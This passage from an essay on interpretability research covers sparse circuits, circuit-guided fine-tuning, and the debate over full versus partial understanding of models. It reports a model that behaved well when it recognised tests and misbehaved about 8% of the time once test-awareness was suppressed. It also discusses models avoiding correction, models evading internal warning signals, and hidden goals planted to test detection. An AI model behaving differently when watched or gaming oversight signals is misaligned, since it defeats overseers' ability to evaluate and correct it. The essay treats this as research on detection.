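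A researcher can then find a circuit in the sparse model, change one of its nodes and carry the change across the bridge to the dense model. The team tried this with a four-layer dense model on two tasks. In the first, a sparse node encoded whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. When the researchers gave the model a double-quoted string but set the node to its single-quote value, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second, a node encoded whether a line of code should end in a colon, as "while True" should but "return True" shouldn't. Changing this node made the dense model more likely to add a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

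These experiments show that the bridge can find information the dense model uses. They are weak evidence that the two models process it in the same steps, because each experiment changed only one hand-picked node. A dense model could represent the type of quotation mark in a matching way but copy it with a different circuit.

There is some evidence that making a model sparse changes how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains a finished dense model so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped with the dense model's by about 40 to 50%, which is more than chance but means the sparse version partly reorganises the computation instead of only removing unimportant parts. The researchers see this reorganisation as the purpose of the method. It helps if the goal is a readable model, but it is a problem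 for anyone who wants to explain the original one.

Size is a further limit. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. Because sparse models need so much more computation than dense ones, they say it will be infeasible to explain a leading model fully in this way. They propose two smaller goals:

- Build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020. If large dense models contain the same recurring patterns, researchers would know what to look for.
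- Bridge a sparse model to a leading one only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal.

The second goal gives up wide coverage for detail where it matters most. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found that a readable pruned circuit can misdescribe even the sparse model it came from, and the second goal has the same problem.

### Using a partial account

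An incomplete account may still be useful for changing a model. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, used circuits to improve four models at maths word problems. A solution has many tokens, so they first had to find where it goes wrong. They generated one right and one wrong solution to each problem, then fed the model longer and longer beginnings of one solution until adding a token changed the final answer it would reach. In a problem about absent pupils, continuing "6 girls were absent, but" with "the" led to the right answer, while "no" led to a wrong one.

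The team next looked for parts of the model that raise the probability of the better token. They learned a switch for every MLP neuron and for the query, key and value parts of the attention heads. Switching a part on doubled its output, and a penalty kept the number of switched-on parts low. They then trained only the selected parts to make the better token more likely. The table compares the gains, in percentage points, with those from two other methods. One trained on the same tokens but could change any part of the model. The other was LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, and it used ordinary training problems.

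| Model | Accuracy before | Parts selected | Gain, selected parts | Gain, any part | Gain, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

The largest gain, 11.4 points in Gemma 2 2B, came from changing 1.59% of the parts. But in every model, allowing changes anywhere gave about the same gain as restricting them to a circuit, so selecting a circuit added little accuracy. Finding the right token mattered more, since the gain in Gemma 2 2B fell to 2.9 points when the team instead used the first token at which the two solutions differed.

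Restricting the changes could still be worthwhile if it protected the model's other abilities, and in one case it did. With the simpler choice of token, Gemma 2 9B lost 4.0 points on a trivia test when any part could change, but only 0.4 when the changes were restricted. But with the better choice of token, neither version lost more than 0.6 points on any of the general tests, in any model. The test problems came from the same 100 templates as the training problems, with different details filled in, so the gains may not carry over to new kinds of problem. The researchers also did not work out what the selected parts compute, so their circuit identifies where to train the models but doesn't explain how they reason.

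In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Goodfire's team used what they had learned about individual subcomponents to rewrite by hand the part of their small model that predicts emoticons. They present this as a proof of concept. Subcomponents are convenient for editing because they are pieces of the model's weights. Transcoder features describe a substitute for the MLP blocks, so it is harder to tell from them which weights to change.

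In practice, the alternative to either kind of edit is ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't require any explanation of the model. LoRA beat circuit-guided training in two of the four models above. Editing by hand could have other advantages, such as making side effects easier to predict, but researchers need to show this on behaviour they weren't trying to change.

Some of the most useful partial tools don't involve circuits. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,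 a 2025 essay by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives this example and argues that such work is a better use of most researchers' time than trying to explain whole models.

### Full understanding or useful tools?

Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse study, defends the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows at once which assumptions were wrong. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model may be behaving well only to avoid correction. He also argues that future models will differ from present ones, and that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

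Gao thinks the field is making measurable progress towards this aim. The 2022 indirect object circuit consisted of whole attention heads with 64 channels each, while the circuits in weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison overstates the progress, as Gao partly concedes, because his team built its models to be easy to interpret. His next target is a fully understood model about as capable as GPT-1 (2018), which could then help researchers understand a somewhat larger one.

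Nanda's team had pursued the same aim and was disappointed. They spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. The error fell, but they couldn't say how low it had to be or how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more by testing the features on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

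*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest method first. It doesn't call for others to abandon full reverse engineering, which it describes as "one bet among several", but it proposes judging that work by results on tasks too. It also notes that important behaviour increasingly involves long written reasoning, tools and many steps, which adds complexity that a circuit for one token doesn't address.

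The Sonnet 4.5 example shows where the two sides differ. Subtracting a direction was quick, worked on a current model and revealed a problem that the tests had missed. However, the 8% could partly be a side effect of disturbing the activations, a problem the essay calls a core difficulty. Someone who understood how the model recognises tests could check whether the intervention had removed only that ability. The pragmatic reply is that nobody understood this when the model was due for release, and the 8% was still far more informative than the 0%.

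A reader's comment on Gao's essay adds another argument for the ambitious side. If developers train a model to satisfy an internal warning signal, the model may learn to avoid triggering the signal while the problem remains. Understanding the cause might let developers fix the problem directly. Another commenter doubts that full understanding is possible, because a model contains too much detail for one person to hold in mind, and because answering even one question with certainty requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Backup heads and negative heads make this hard to show in practice.

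A strict standard of explanation can be demanding even for very small networks. *AlgZoo*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC asks for an explanation that predicts a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples. One network with 10 parameters has to identify which of two numbers is smaller. The researchers analysed its weights and predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating such a low error rate by running the network would take tens of thousands of examples.

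The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do and built a better network by hand using the same idea, but they couldn't use this understanding to predict the original network's accuracy well. In August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

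The standard is much stricter than the one Gao's team applied, and most of the practical uses discussed so far don't need it. The result is therefore weak evidence against partial tools, but strong evidence that a complete account of a large language model is a long way off. ARC concludes that, because language models can easily do these tasks, any method meant to explain such models fully should first succeed on the small networks.

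An AI Frontiers essay goes further and argues that mechanistic interpretability is a poor bet. Its best argument is that a model's abilities are stored in terabytes of weights, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave almost all of that out. Such an explanation leaves out the rare, awkward cases first, and those matter most for safety. If a short explanation did capture everything, the model could be far smaller than it is. The essay recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule.

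The argument works against a summary of the whole model, but less well against an explanation that people consult in parts. Nobody can hold a large program in mind, but programmers can read the part relevant to a particular fault. This reply depends on people being able to study parts of a model separately, and the low specificity of component circuits is some reason to doubt that they can. The warning about rare cases is well founded, since the character-counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku also respond to a marker in code.

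The essay also says the returns have been close to nonexistent. Nanda's team is more positive about partial work, citing discoveries such as models planning ahead and representing which people they know facts about. They also credit sparse autoencoders with helping to find unexpected things inside a model. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) likewise says that success stories are increasing quickly. The critics and the pragmatists overlap in practice, since subtracting a direction from a model's activations is the kind of method AI Frontiers recommends. They disagree more about how much funding detailed work on mechanisms deserves than about which tools work now.

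### Why finding no circuit proves little

The case for wide coverage is strongest when researchers want to show that a model lacks a mechanism, such as one for recognising when it is being tested, because they need a search that would probably have found the mechanism if it existed. Showing that a mechanism exists only requires finding it and changing the model's behaviour by intervening on it.

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the mechanism exists, and d the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism exists is

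p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With p at 50%, the results are:

| Chance the search would find it | Probability it exists after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

If the mechanism could be anywhere and the search examined a random 5% of the model's computation, d would be at most about 5%, and finding nothing would hardly change the odds.

A search aimed at one mechanism can do better than a random search with the same coverage, because researchers can choose prompts that should activate the mechanism. But circuit finding starts from a behaviour that researchers can produce and measure, so it can't begin if the mechanism acts only on prompts that nobody thought to try. Backup parts can also hide a mechanism, because ablating one copy of it may change nothing. Labelling weights doesn't require choosing a behaviour in advance, but even in the sparse code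 model, 85% of the sampled weights have no label that passes the strictest test.

Researchers can estimate d by deliberately training something into a model and testing whether others can find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites an experiment in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to uncover it. If a method finds nearly all planted goals, its failure to find one in another model is stronger evidence that none is there. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, so the success rate is probably an upper estimate of d.
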